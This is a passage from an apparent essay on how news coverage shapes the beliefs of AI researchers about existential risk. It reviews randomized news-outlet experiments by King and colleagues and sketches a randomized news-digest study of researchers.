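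Delaying a story can also help separate the effect of an event from the effect of its coverage. If the people in a field know about an accident for three weeks before a newspaper reports it, their opinions during those weeks show the effect of the accident alone. Any further change after the report is more likely to come from the coverage. The New York Times strike of 1978 happened to separate publication from reporters' choices, and a researcher who could delay stories could do the same deliberately.

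### An experiment that randomised the news

King, Schneer and White (2017) did this in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*. They recruited 48 American outlets, mostly small, and 33 took part in the main experiments. The negotiations took years because letting outsiders decide what to cover and when to publish went against any reputable outlet's code of ethics, according to Harvard Magazine's *How news outlets have the power to change conversation*.

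King and colleagues solved this problem by randomising only what editors were willing to leave to chance. For each experiment they picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate, and two to five outlets volunteered to cover it together. The journalists chose a specific subject within that area and wrote the articles, which could not depend on breaking news. The researchers could reject a subject, and the outlets could withdraw before the random assignment.

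King and colleagues then chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected no big news in that policy area, and flipped a coin to decide which week the articles would run, usually on a Tuesday. The other week served as the control. Because the assignment was random, surprise events were as likely to fall in one as in the other. The outlets mostly complied, publishing an average of 10.66 articles in the policy area in the assigned weeks and 7.72 in the control weeks.

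King and colleagues ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016 and counted posts on Twitter. On the first day, posts about the policy area rose by 19.4% and the number of people posting rose by 23.9%. Over six days, about three extra articles produced 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's volume or 10.4% of a normal week's. The effect had faded to about zero by the sixth day. It was similar for Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and users with many or few followers.

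The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' position. King and colleagues caution that this doesn't necessarily mean anyone changed their mind, since people who already agreed may have posted more.

The size of the main effect is uncertain. To save money, King and colleagues kept adding experiments until the result was statistically significant, and they say a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to twice the estimate. Only about 570 of the extra posts concerned the specific subject of the articles, and the rest were about the broader policy area. Even so, the experiment showed that researchers can randomise real news in real outlets.

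### Measuring experts instead of the public

The same method could answer the question about AI researchers only if it measured private belief instead of public posts, which can change while private belief does not. After each week assigned by coin flip, a random part of an expert panel would have to answer a private survey.

The articles would also have to appear where AI researchers would see them. King and colleagues worked with outlets such as The Progressive and High Country News, which few machine learning researchers are likely to read. If one researcher in ten read the articles and 5% of those readers became worried as a result, the share of worried researchers across the field would rise by half a percentage point. Detecting a change that small with separate samples would take about 157,000 people in each group, nearly as many as on the entire list of authors that O'Donovan and colleagues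 built.

Timing is another obstacle. A one-week comparison suits Twitter posts that fade within days, but a researcher may take months to reconsider a belief. If each pair of periods lasted four months instead of two weeks, 35 experiments would take almost 12 years. Quiet periods in AI news would also be hard to find. No responsible editor would let a coin flip decide when to run a story like Coxon's resignation, so the experiment could test features and interviews but not the breaking news that dominated September.

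### Sending articles to individual researchers

Randomising people instead of weeks avoids most of these problems. A team could recruit AI researchers for a free daily news digest and randomly assign each of them one of two versions. Both would contain real articles from the same outlets, but one would include stories about existential risk and the other would replace them with stories on other AI topics, such as chips or jobs. Everyone would answer the panel's questions before the digest began, after two months, and a year later.

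Most AI researchers will see the biggest stories anyway, so the digest should rely on good reporting that few of them would otherwise see. The experiment would then measure only the effect of additional coverage. Because colleagues talk to each other, the team might give everyone in a laboratory the same version. The team should compare researchers by the version they were sent, whether or not they opened it, because those who find the warnings silly may stop reading.

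Anand, King and colleagues (2025) did something close to this with ordinary readers in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*. They worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, and showed volunteers a copy of its home page. The top story said either, truthfully, that crime had fallen for five years in a row or, falsely, that it had risen. Of those who saw the true story, 68.5% then said that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one.

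The story made almost no difference to how safe people felt walking alone after dark, or to whether they wanted facial recognition in public places. Three more experiments, on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap, had similar results. Each of the four experiments had between 3,251 and 4,296 participants. Reading one story easily changed people's factual beliefs but barely changed their attitudes, at least when measured moments later.

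An AI researcher who reads that many Anthropic employees fear extinction is also reading a claim about colleagues, which the newspaper presents as fact. If researchers respond as the German readers did, the article would raise their estimate of how many colleagues are afraid but not their own estimate of the danger. That could still make a worried researcher more willing to speak in public. An experiment that measured only researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction would miss these changes.
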